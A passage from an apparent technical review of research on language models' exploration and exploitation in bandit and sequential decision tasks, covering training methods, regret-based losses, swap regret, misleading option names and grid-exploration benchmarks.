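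In this example, the model's choice matches the conclusion it wrote. The error comes earlier, when it draws that conclusion from its values. This looks as much like faulty reasoning as like a failure to act on sound reasoning, which also limits what the gap implies about coherence. Confusion about infinity is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers report similar results from preliminary tests in which they told the model that infinite values always win and that it should try untried buttons first.

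*PaperGuide* (2026), which trains models to draft a plan before they search scientific papers, repeats the test with three arms on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model mostly failed at the calculation, reasoning correctly in only 13.7% of rounds, and it made the right choice in 41.6% of those. Guessing among three arms would be right a third of the time, so the 13.7% probably means that many of its answers contained no usable values. After the planning training, the two figures rose to 16.5% and 50.3%.

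### Training, bonuses and forced trials

Schmied and colleagues next trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn reward. The models wrote their own reasoning, chose a button and received its payoff, or a penalty of 5 if the answer named no valid button. Another penalty kept each model from drifting far from its original version. The researchers trained the models on 512 bandits and tested them on new ones.

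The 2B model's coverage rose by 12 points with 10 arms and 13 points with 20. In the repetition test, its share of frequent choices fell from 96% to 67%. Its regret also fell, though not to UCB's level. The gains depended on written reasoning. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained model that reasoned in writing. When the researchers doubled the limit on reasoning length, the trained 2B model did as well as the trained 9B model.

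Extra exploration does not always lower regret within 50 rounds. In one comparison, the trained 9B model had higher regret than the untrained one, and the researchers suggest that it explored too much for such a short run. Training with reinforcement learning also does not always prevent long-run failures. *When Greedy Wins* reports that trained agents abandoned the best arm more often than the untrained model did.

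The researchers also added a bonus of 1 during training whenever the 2B model tried a new arm. This raised its coverage from 50% to 70%, which is unsurprising because the bonus directly rewards coverage. Regret also fell, which is better evidence that the model had been exploring too little.

Replacing 10% of choices with random ones, as in epsilon-greedy, helped less, with only minor benefits. If a model has left three or four of ten arms untried, these random choices would reach only one or two of them over 50 rounds.

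The most effective remedy, forcing one trial of every arm at the start of each run, needed no training and lowered regret for all three sizes. In the first version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues write that the 27B model almost closed the gap to UCB. The conference version omits that statement but still reports large improvements. With ten arms, then, the trials that the models had skipped would have reduced total regret within 50 rounds, which answers the objection about short runs in that case.

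Forced trials do not show that a model will explore well afterwards. With ten arms, only 40 rounds remain after the forced trials, few enough that a purely greedy agent can also do well. UCB returns to an arm with an unlucky first reward, but this matters more in longer runs.

### Larger and newer models

Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models, but they did not test the strongest models of the time. Later work partly addresses whether the findings hold, mostly in other tasks.

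*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) counted the arms that Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried. With three arms and meaningless labels, the models' exploration was generally close to UCB's. This test is much easier than the ten-arm bandits, because an agent that tries just two new arms after its first choice has tried them all.

A model that intends to explore may still learn little from doing so. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. But how strongly they stated this intent did not correlate with how rare or novel their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. The models did act on their intentions, but they chose options close to those they had already tried.

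Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a maze to fetch a key and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences from its moves. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after written reasoning. However, the preference estimates predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing, so part of the measured gap may come from poor estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved towards it anyway, which is more direct evidence of a gap.

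*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests the strongest models in this group in a simulation where a model orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. The model has to infer hidden problems, such as port congestion, from noisy signs and write down its diagnosis each week. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Yet two of the four had higher costs than a simple ordering rule that ignored the signs.

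In runs with lasting problems, 34% to 43% of the weeks that a model had diagnosed correctly still ended with the importer out of stock. Deb and Krishnan caution that models tend to detect the most severe weeks, when shortages are hardest to avoid. The two models with the highest costs also had the fewest shortages in weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Their decision records suggest that they overreacted, spending more on protection than it saved.

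## Training for low regret, and the greedier strategies it can produce

Reinforcement learning made Gemma 2 try more arms, and its regret fell. But training can also lower average regret by teaching a model to exploit sooner, which may make it more likely to abandon the best arm. *When Greedy Wins*, by Sanxing Chen and colleagues, compares several training methods and examines the strategies they produce.

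### One teacher and three rewards

Chen and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5, released in 2024. The main setting had five arms, with normally distributed means and rewards, as in the Gemma 2 experiments. The prompt summarized the history, and the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an arm. Training runs lasted 50 rounds and test runs lasted 300.

One method was supervised fine-tuning on UCB. The researchers took about 32,000 situations from UCB's runs and generated an answer to each from a template, which works out UCB's value for every arm and picks the highest. (The fine-tuning in BanditBench had taught only UCB's choices.) The other methods used reinforcement learning, with three different rewards:

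- the payoff that the chosen arm actually gave
- a reward based on regret, which depends on the chosen arm's true mean
- a reward of 1 if the model picked the arm that UCB would have picked from the same history, and 0 otherwise

The regret-based reward is

r = 1 − (μ⋆ − μ(aₜ)) / (μ⋆ − μ_min),

where μ_min is the lowest of the arms' means. The best arm earns 1 and the worst earns 0. If their means are 1.2 and −0.8, an arm with a mean of 0.7 always earns 0.75, whether its actual payoff was lucky or unlucky. The researchers can compute this because they created the bandit. The model sees only payoffs in its prompt, so it still has to explore.

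Chen and colleagues write that this reward reduces noise without changing which strategy is best in theory. That holds within one bandit, but across many bandits the division gives each the same range, so a bandit whose means span 0.1 counts as much as one whose means span 3. The best strategy under this reward may therefore differ from the one that earns the highest payoff across all the bandits.

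### What average reward hides

The table shows the results for the 7B model on 64 new bandits of the kind used in training. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent never picked the best arm from round 150 to the end.

| Agent | Average reward, 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Best arm chosen, 300 rounds | Greedy choices, 300 rounds | Suffix failures from round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
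| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded with payoffs | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded by regret | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

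After 300 rounds, the greedy rule still had a slightly higher average reward than Thompson sampling, although it had abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs. Its advantage came from the early rounds. After round 50, Thompson sampling earned about 1.05 per round and the greedy rule about 1.03, so Thompson sampling would probably overtake it in a longer run.

The model rewarded for matching UCB had one of the two highest average rewards, but it abandoned the best arm more often than any other agent except the greedy one. It chose the best arm almost always in some runs and very rarely in the rest.

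The untrained model did not explore well, although it never abandoned the best arm. It picked the arm with the best average in only 65% of rounds, and even after round 50 it chose the truly best arm only about two thirds of the time. Training corrected this fault. Nothing in the table suggests that the untrained model would catch up in a longer run, since after round 50 it earned about 0.84 per round, compared with 1.08 for the model rewarded for matching UCB. The added risk of lock-in matters more when the trained models are compared with UCB or Thompson sampling than with the untrained model.

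The difference from UCB is only three runs, six against three, and a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time if both had the same true failure rate. The 3B model gives somewhat stronger evidence. After training to match UCB, it had suffix failures in 11 of 64 runs, and chance would produce such a difference from UCB's three only about one time in twenty. But training did not always increase failures. The untrained 3B model had them in 12.5% of runs, compared with 7.8% after training on payoffs and 1.6% after training on regret. The versions trained on payoffs and regret still earned only 0.69 and 0.75 on average, far below the 1.04 of the 3B model fine-tuned on UCB.

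The suffix failure rate also doesn't measure how much reward the agent lost. The gap between the best arm and the next is random in these bandits, and an agent loses little by abandoning an arm that is only 0.05 better than the one it settles on. Results under heavier noise are better evidence that greediness hurts performance. When Chen and colleagues kept the arms' means between 0 and 1 but increased the noise, the trained models did poorly, which the researchers attribute to the models' greedy bias.

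### A bonus that never grows

The 7B model rewarded for matching UCB did not learn UCB's formula. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used the rule

average reward so far + C√(ln(n + 1) / n),

where n is the number of times it has picked that arm and C is a constant, set to 1 in the responses that the paper reproduces. UCB has ln t in place of ln(n + 1), where t counts all rounds. UCB's bonus for a neglected arm therefore keeps growing, while in the model's rule nothing about that arm changes until the model picks it again.

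Suppose an arm with a true mean of 1.5 gives 0 on its first trial, and the only other arm averages 1. Under the model's rule, the better arm has a score of √(ln 2), about 0.83, for the rest of the run. The other arm's score stays above 1 as long as its average does, so the model never returns to the better arm. The UCB teacher, which weighted its bonus by 0.5, would return at about round 125.

That is already slow. The teacher explored less than standard UCB, which gives its exploration bonus a weight of √2 (about 1.4), and its own failures in the table also come from returning to arms too rarely. Those failures would eventually end, because an arm's bonus grows without limit while the arm goes unchosen.

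With rewards of 0 or 1, the model settled on a bonus of C/√n, which has the same flaw. This flaw matters mainly in longer runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' UCB benchmark used the same bonus with C = 1 and rarely abandoned the best arm in 100 rounds.

The model did not closely follow even its own rule. In one response it left out the square root for several arms, so an arm with two trials got a bonus of 0.549 instead of 0.741. When it departed from the rule, it chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

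### Why matching UCB rewarded greedy choice

Chen and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that the teacher, UCB, is itself mostly greedy. As a run goes on, UCB's bonuses shrink and it increasingly picks the arm with the best average. It already does so in 83% of the first 50 rounds, the length of a training run. A model that always made the greedy choice would therefore match UCB in about 83% of the situations UCB encounters. The model can learn when to explore only from the remaining 17%.

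Arithmetic errors are the other part of the explanation. Early in training, the model wrote the correct UCB formula but often miscalculated. In one response, it gave the leading arm a bonus of 0.302 instead of 0.552. The model receives a single reward for its whole answer, so if a miscalculation leads to the wrong arm, training makes the correct formula less likely along with the error. A greedier rule is less sensitive to these errors because it relies more on the averages, which are already in the prompt. The model's rule also doesn't require adding up the total number of rounds, which the prompt does not state.

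This account fits the model's responses, but no experiment isolates the cause. One test would be to give the model a calculator during training and see whether it keeps the correct formula.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids part of the problem by teaching the calculation directly, and the fine-tuned model followed UCB more closely. But a version trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 had never seen negative averages, and it made mistakes when adding them. In one setting with negative rewards, it then chose an arm other than the one it had valued highest in 78% of cases. This rose to 89% when the researchers lowered all the rewards by 1 and fell to 44% when they raised them by 1. This resembles Gemma 2's knowing-doing gap, but here the gap varies with how familiar the numbers are.

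An agent trained on either of the two other rewards, payoffs or regret, could in principle learn to explore without a teacher, because a trial that reveals a better arm increases later rewards. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* proposes three conditions under which an agent that only maximizes reward will learn to explore. The environment must have recurring structure, the agent must have memory, and training must credit choices for rewards that arrive much later.

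Chen and colleagues' settings limit that last condition. They discount rewards by 5% per round, so a reward 20 rounds away counts for about 36% of an immediate one, and one 50 rounds away for about 8%. Even an ideal agent with this discounting would sometimes abandon the best arm permanently, because trying it again sacrifices immediate reward for later gains that count for little. The researchers also kept whichever saved version of each model had the lowest regret, a criterion that doesn't directly penalize lock-in.

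Some later methods assign credit across several attempts at the same task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that a model trained this way solved 74.4% of Minesweeper games within three attempts, 19% more than the best model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and that its behavior stayed more varied. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) used a similar approach on Qwen3 models and found that, on maze and Mastermind tasks absent from training, they learned more across attempts than models trained on single attempts. However, success within a few attempts does not measure long-run regret, because it leaves out anything the agent would learn later.

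### Regret as the training loss

In bandits, the regret-based reward scores one choice at a time. Park and colleagues earlier proposed training on the regret of a whole run with full-information feedback. In its ideal form, their regret-loss is the model's regret on the worst possible sequence of losses.

Finding the worst sequence is usually too hard, so the training loss averages a function of the model's regret over a batch of random sequences, giving more weight to those with higher regret. For example, each sequence can be weighted by its regret raised to a power k. A sequence with a regret of 4 gets twice the weight of one with a regret of 2 if k = 1, and 1,024 times the weight if k = 10. As the batch and k grow, the weighted average approaches the worst-case regret.

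This loss needs no labels of correct actions, which may not exist in advance when the model faces an adversary. Regret can be computed after the run from only the model's probabilities and the losses, since the best option's total is a simple sum. By contrast, imitating UCB requires a teacher, and Park and colleagues' explanation of GPT-4's behavior requires texts that name the best option.

### What one attention layer learns

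The main theorem concerns a single layer of linear attention. In a language model, attention combines the items in the input into a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the items themselves. Here the items are the loss vectors of past rounds instead of text. Park and colleagues prove that for a squared regret-loss on random losses centered on zero, every global minimum gives the layer the same output. If the options' losses are independent and have the same distribution, that output is a negative constant times the sum of past losses. After a final step that brings the output into the allowed range, the rule is FTRL with a squared penalty.

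Squaring the regret is essential because minimizing average regret would teach the model nothing. The random losses average zero and past losses do not predict future ones, so every strategy has an expected total loss of zero, and average regret is the same for FTRL as for random guessing. Squaring gives extra weight to large regrets, which arise mostly on sequences where one option happens to do much better than the rest. Leaning towards the options with the lowest past losses reduces regret on those sequences. It increases regret on sequences where the lead keeps changing, but the best option has a smaller advantage there.

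In this theorem, the agent's decision is a point inside a ball, not a set of probabilities over options, and training omits the final step. A more general theorem also covers larger Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It implies that a Transformer becomes a no-regret learner if it minimizes the regret-loss on enough data and its architecture can express a no-regret algorithm. But this assumes that training finds the minimum, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

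Park and colleagues tested small Transformers that read and output numbers. On random losses, their regret was comparable to that of FTRL and GPT-4. In repeated games, their regret was similar to FTRL's, and GPT-4 did better.

### Fine-tuning language models on their own best runs

Regret-loss is hard to apply to a full language model. The model writes its reasoning and decision one token at a time, and regret is available only after a program has extracted the decision from the text. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, use regret to select training data instead. The procedure repeats four steps:

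1. The model plays the same problem several times.
2. A program computes the regret of each run.
3. The researchers keep the runs with the lowest regret.
4. They fine-tune the model to reproduce the text of those runs, including its reasoning.

They applied this method to small open models and to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows full-information results for Gemma-2-9B with three options. The model was trained on 25-round runs and tested on 50 runs of 50 rounds.

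| Losses | Average regret before | Average regret after | Average regret, FTRL | Worst run before | Worst run after | Worst run, FTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20.6 | 20.5 | 28.0 | 137 | 93 | 50 |
| Uniform | 28.5 | 12.1 | 38.9 | 227 | 122 | 55 |
| Sine trend | 18.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 187 | 140 | 54 |

Training more than halved average regret on uniform losses but left it almost unchanged on Gaussian losses. The worst runs improved on all three loss types, but their regret was still about twice that of FTRL's worst runs or more, even where the model's average regret was lower than FTRL's. GPT-4o mini improved less. Its average regret over 25 rounds fell from 22.3 to 17.1 on uniform losses and by smaller amounts on the other two loss types.

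The evidence from bandits is weaker. In tests with three arms, the fitted growth exponent of regret fell from 0.76 to 0.68 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.69 to 0.59 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.73 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But the distributions of final regret before and after training did not differ significantly at the 5% level for any of the models (p = 0.28, 0.28 and 0.089, respectively). GPT-4o mini did change its behavior in a useful way, from spreading its choices across all arms throughout the run to concentrating them as the run went on.

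Results were mixed when the arms' means drifted over time. The share of runs in which GPT-4o mini never chose the best arm in the last 2% of rounds fell from 32% to 18% in one setting, stayed at 22% in another and rose from 18% to 22% in a third.

In bandits, selecting runs by regret can also favor lucky runs over skillful ones. The run with the lowest possible regret picks the best arm in round 1 and never tries another. If the researchers sampled enough runs and kept only the best, the training data would consist entirely of such runs. A model that imitated them perfectly would pick its first arm at random and never switch. With three equally likely arms, it would have a suffix failure in two thirds of runs. The reported experiments show no such collapse. In tests on a new reward distribution, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B had fewer suffix failures, counted from early rounds, after training than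 before.

*Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* also contains a proof, but only for full-information feedback. The proof assumes one linear attention layer, normally distributed rewards and an unlimited number of sampled runs, of which only the best one counts. Under these assumptions, the layer learns from examples that always play the option that turns out best, whatever the history so far. The history does not reveal that option in advance, so the layer's best prediction gives more weight to the current leader, but not all of it. Once projected onto the allowed range, this prediction is again FTRL. The proof does not apply to the language models in the experiments, which have many layers and generate text.

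### Swap regret

Ordinary regret compares an agent with a single fixed option. Swap regret asks how much the agent would have gained by replacing each option with another wherever it had used it. For a rule σ that assigns a replacement to every option, it is

max over σ of Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a) [ℓₜ(a) − ℓₜ(σ(a))].

Suppose an agent plays A for 50 rounds and B for 50, losing 0.5 in each round. Option C would have lost 0 in each round when the agent played A and 1 in each round when it played B. A and B would each have lost 1 in each round when the agent played the other. The agent's total loss is 50. Always playing C would also have lost 50, and always playing A or always playing B would have lost 75, so the agent's ordinary regret is zero. But its swap regret is 25, because replacing A with C and keeping B would have saved 25.

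Swap regret, the stricter measure, gives a stronger result in games. If every player has sublinear swap regret, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing its action even after learning which one it was assigned. A coarse correlated equilibrium only guarantees that no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before learning its assignment.

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the regret-loss to swap regret. The network has one attention unit for each option, which gives probabilities for what to play in place of that option. The network then finds a set of overall probabilities that these replacements leave unchanged, and plays according to it. Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm works the same way.

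Park and Ozdaglar prove that the parameters that reproduce this algorithm are a stationary point of the swap-regret loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. For ordinary regret, they prove the corresponding result for FTRL with an entropy penalty, with true probabilities over options and no correction after training. These results are weaker than the earlier theorem, which established a global minimum. Training that reached the stationary point exactly would stop there, but the proof does not show that training gets there or that no better solution exists.

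Their experiments suggest that training can come close to an FTRL rule, at least in very small problems. With three options and 20 rounds, they trained a single layer for ordinary regret from random starting values. Its probabilities differed from those of the best-fitting FTRL rule by an average of 2.7 percentage points of total probability.

Park and Ozdaglar tested the swap-regret network in a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors, measuring how much a player could gain by replacing one action with another. After 20 rounds this gain was 0.063, compared with 0.062 for Blum and Mansour's algorithm and 0.111 for random play. To get this result, they had to multiply the trained parameters by the number of options, because the losses were larger in training than in play. Without that correction the gain was 0.097. They leave training full language models on swap regret to future work.

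## Separate tests of exploration and exploitation, and the effect of option names

An agent can have high regret because it tried the best option too few times, or because it misread the results it already had. Regret alone does not distinguish these causes, and training that lowers regret may improve either exploration or exploitation. Researchers have therefore begun to test the two separately. Some of these tests use options with meaningful names, which can lead a model straight to a good option or stop it from looking for a better one.

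### Reading a finished history

Harris and Slivkins isolated exploitation with a puzzle that requires a single decision. The model reads a finished history of T rounds with five arms, whose rewards are 0 or 1, and must pick the arm with the highest average reward. The history shows every arm's reward in every round, so the model has no need to explore. One arm has a mean of 1/2 + Δ/2 and the others have a mean of 1/2 − Δ/2. The researchers generated ten histories for each of ten values of Δ from 0 to 0.5.

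An answer is correct if it names the arm with the highest average reward in the history, even if that arm was just lucky. The difficulty therefore depends on the gap between the two highest averages. After 20 rounds, averages of 0.60 and 0.55 differ by one reward, so one counting error can change the answer.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and their scores tended to fall as histories grew longer and gaps narrowed. GPT-5-mini gave the correct answer at every gap and length tested. The puzzle is slightly easier than reading an ordinary bandit history because every arm has the same number of trials, so the model can compare totals without dividing.

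These results help explain why GPT-4 failed on the five-armed bandit when it had only the raw history. A model that cannot tell which arm has the highest average so far cannot exploit that arm and has no sound basis for deciding which arms to try again. But misreading the history cannot explain why GPT-4 also abandoned the best arm when a program supplied the averages.

GPT-5-mini's perfect score also doesn't show that it explores, since an agent that always picks the leading arm follows the greedy rule. In the delegation test by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5 could see both helpers' records but still often settled on the worse one.

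A model that reads histories reliably is still useful if a program does the exploring. In explore-then-commit, the program tries every arm a fixed number of times, and the model then picks one arm for all remaining rounds. Harris and Slivkins point out that their scores translate directly into regret for this algorithm.

### When the best arm depends on the context

The next puzzle is a contextual bandit. A screen shows a few numbers between −1 and 1, and each button's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The model doesn't know the weights, but it sees past screens with a reward for every button, each including noise with a standard deviation of 1. It then must pick a button for a new screen. The correct answer is the button with the highest true expected reward.

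The baseline is linear regression, which estimates each button's weights from its past rewards. With two buttons and two numbers on the screen, it has only six quantities to estimate, and it assumes the right kind of formula. Its score is therefore close to the best any method could achieve.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect with one number on the screen, two buttons and 50 past rounds. With two numbers, the GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but all of these models did worse than the regression. The prompt may have made the task harder, because the sample prompt in the paper's appendix describes rewards of 0 or 1, while the rewards in the experiment were normally distributed.

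A code interpreter, which lets a model write and run Python programs, considerably improved the performance of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 with the interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without one. With the interpreter, the GPT-4 experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and less than five minutes without it.

Harris and Slivkins also tried shortening the history in three ways:

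- **Nearest neighbors:** the prompt includes only the past rounds whose screens were most similar to the new one.
- **Clustering:** a program groups similar screens and reports each button's average reward for each group.
- **Both:** the prompt includes only the groups closest to the new screen.

GPT-4 chose correctly between 80% and 90% of the time with each of the three methods when there were two numbers, two buttons and 4,000 past rounds, a history far too long to fit in its prompt. Its scores fell to between 60% and 85% when it reasoned in writing first.

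The summaries helped less with five numbers and five buttons, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. With clustering alone, GPT-4o did little better than guessing. It reached about 50% with nearest neighbors and about 60% with both. All three scores were well below the regression's. One likely reason is that a few groups cannot cover the possible combinations of five numbers. Nearest neighbors avoids that problem but discards most of the data. An average of ten rewards still has a standard error of 0.32, whereas regression uses every past round to estimate the weights.

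Linear regression also outperformed the language models when its formula did not fit the task. In a puzzle described in words, the model enters a room and chooses among petting an animal, using a tool, eating some food, pressing a button and leaving. The rewards depend on combinations of features. For example, using a key earns a high reward only if there is a chest and no bear, and the best button color changes with the time of day. The regression cannot represent such combinations, but it still picked the best action 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o scored lower with every aid. GPT-4o did worst with the code interpreter, a tool that does not help much if the model chooses an unsuitable analysis.

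The researchers repeated the test with BanditBench's film recommendations, using 200 past rounds and ratings from 0 to 5. Regression earned an average rating of 4.06. GPT-5.2 earned 3.46 when given the full history and 3.83 when given the ten nearest neighbors. The much smaller GPT-5-nano improved from 2.73 to 3.86 with the same change, so it did about as well as the larger model when given a suitable summary. Regression had an advantage here because BanditBench's ratings follow a linear formula.

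### Proposing candidates from a huge set

Standard bandit algorithms need a manageable number of arms. With 1,682 films and 1,000 rounds, for example, UCB would run out of rounds before it had tried each film once. Harris and Slivkins therefore asked language models to propose a few candidates, then ran UCB on those candidates for 1,000 rounds. They call this using the model to explore, and they report that it works well.

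In the film task, the model saw the full list of titles and chose 10 or 19 films for a user whose taste it did not know. Each film's reward was the user's rating, scaled from 0 to 1, and an algorithm filled in missing ratings. With ten films from Mistral-7B, a small open model, UCB earned about 735 of a possible 1,000. It earned 672 with ten from Qwen-2.5 and 570 with ten random films. With 19 films, UCB earned between 675 and 678 with either model's list, compared with 617 with one random film from each genre.

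In the second task, GPT-4o proposed titles for a scientific paper after reading its abstract. A separate model measured how similar in meaning each proposal was to the real title, and this similarity was the expected reward. Across the six areas of physics for which the study lists results, the average similarity was 0.70 when GPT-4o proposed one title and 0.74 when it proposed five. A method that selected five titles of other papers averaged 0.43.

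The third task used open questions such as "What is the purpose of art?", with a deliberately contrarian answer as the hidden target. GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-3 and Mistral-7B all scored about 0.5 to 0.6, usually doing best with three or four candidates. More candidates increase the chance that one is good, but UCB must spend more rounds testing the poor ones.

The baselines in the last two tasks are weak. In the title task, the baseline borrowed titles but could not use the real one, while the model could write a title for the abstract. For the open questions, the baseline picked random points in the embedding space and scored below 0.1. The researchers mention a 384-dimensional space, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.05, so almost any sensible answer on the topic would beat this baseline.

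These tasks also test a different ability from the one GPT-4 lacked on the five-armed bandit. The model proposes its candidates before seeing any rewards, so it relies on what it learned in training about films, titles and common answers. UCB then decides which candidates to try again after low early rewards. In the title task, GPT-4o's first proposal accounted for nearly all the reward, and the other four added only 0.04 on average. The results are good evidence that a model's knowledge can narrow a huge set of options, but they do not show that the model can explore by learning from feedback.

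### When names mislead

A model that relies on the meaning of option names can also choose badly when the names are misleading. Austin and colleagues tested this in *Semantic Bandits* over ten rounds, with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. In the main experiments the rewards had no noise, so one trial of each arm was enough to identify the best. The prompt gave each arm's number of trials and average reward.

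The arms' names were of four kinds:

- random strings, such as "f4tjo5"
- rank labels: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- words with positive, neutral or negative associations, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful"
- descriptions that call for general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for fields on a farm

In the helpful version, the best arm had the most promising name. In the misleading version, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms. They ran each combination ten times in up to three settings: an abstract bandit, a farm and a clothing shop.

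Regret here is a share of the maximum, the amount an agent would lose by always picking the worst arm. Trying each arm once and then staying with the best gives a regret of 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, or 0.15. UCB also scored 0.15. The table shows the results for the abstract bandit, with rank labels in every column except the first.

| Model | Random names | Names help | Names mislead | Mislead, with warning | Mislead, with warning and "explore" |
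|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

With helpful names, Qwen3-32B picked the arm labelled "Highest Reward" in every round. With misleading names, it had tried an average of 1.1 arms after three rounds and 1.7 after ten, so in many runs it stayed with the worst arm throughout. With random names, it tried all three arms. Its regret of 0.00 with helpful names therefore came from following the label, not from learning. Qwen's behavior would beat trying every arm only if rank labels misled in fewer than about one case in five.

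Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite relied on the names much less. It tried an average of 2.8 arms when the names were helpful and 2.9 when they were misleading, though in the misleading case it had tried only 2.4 by the third round. Misleading names affected it more in the clothing shop, where the arms were named after garments and the prompt described the weather. When a garment unsuited to the weather had the highest reward, Gemini tried only 2.2 garments on average and its regret was 0.56.

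The effect of the rank labels may exaggerate how much associations alone can mislead a model. "Highest Reward" is in effect a statement about the arm, so when the label is wrong, a model that trusts it is relying on false information. With positive and negative words in the abstract bandit, Qwen's regret was 0.09 when the words helped and 0.29 when they misled, while Gemini's was 0.15 in both cases. Whether trusting a name is a mistake depends on how often names are informative, which matters for judging whether such choices are coherent.

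OLMo-3.1-32B often failed to explore even without meaningful names. In the farm and clothing shop scenarios, its regret with random names was 0.47, close to the 0.50 expected from an agent that picks one arm at random and never switches.

A warning that names might be misleading reduced the harm for all three models in the table. Adding "Make sure to explore" helped Qwen and OLMo further but increased Gemini's regret. Gemini was already trying the arms, and after the added instruction it kept returning to bad ones. The same instructions raised regret when the names were helpful, from 0.00 to 0.17 for Qwen.

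The sign of the rewards also affected regret. When Austin and colleagues changed the rewards to −25, −50 and −75, the differences between the arms stayed the same, and so did the best strategy. Yet with misleading rank labels, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 and OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28. An agent that expected a reward of about zero from an untried arm would behave this way, staying with an arm that gave 25 and leaving one that gave −75.

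With ten runs per condition, small differences between the models mean little. The comparison also favors Gemini, which could reason at any length, while the researchers limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning to save computing time. This may explain some of the difference between Gemini and the other two.

### Errors on a hidden map

To test stronger models, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed meaningful names altogether in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. The agent moves one cell at a time through a grid it can only partly see. Some cells contain tasks with random names such as "D7UX", and many tasks have prerequisites. If the agent finds a task before completing its prerequisites, it must return later. It succeeds if it completes a final task within a limit of three steps per open cell.

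The researchers score each step according to what a sensible agent could be doing at that point:

- If no task that the agent has found is ready to complete, it should head for an unvisited cell, so a wasted step counts as an exploration error.
- If the final task is ready, or other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain, the agent should head for a ready task. A wasted step counts as an exploitation error.
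- If there are both ready tasks and unvisited cells, either is acceptable, and a wasted step counts as both kinds of error.

A step is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any suitable destination. Under this rule alone, an agent could move back and forth between two destinations forever without wasting a step, since each step brings it closer to one of them. The researchers therefore also count repetition since the agent last made progress. When there are several destinations, a step is an error if it closes a new loop, or if it uses the same path or visits the same cell for a third time or more.

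Of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every run. Exploration errors, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates across models, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. Part of this difference arises because an agent cannot complete a task it has not found, so a failed run is likely to contain a long search with many wasted steps.

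Some of the exploration errors came from poor record-keeping. When a program added a list of visited cells, unvisited neighboring cells and ready tasks to each prompt, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 52% to 89%. The models could have worked out everything in the list from the history. Telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration raised its success rate to 80%, while telling it to prioritize exploitation lowered the rate to 50%.

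The effect of meaningful names again varied by model. When the tasks were renamed as steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, but it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. These percentages appear to come from only 20 runs each, in which case GPT-4.1 went from three successes to nine.

Nothing on the map is random, so an agent learns everything about a cell in one visit. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether an agent will retry a good option after bad luck, which is the main difficulty in a stochastic bandit.

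### Exploring or confirming under noise

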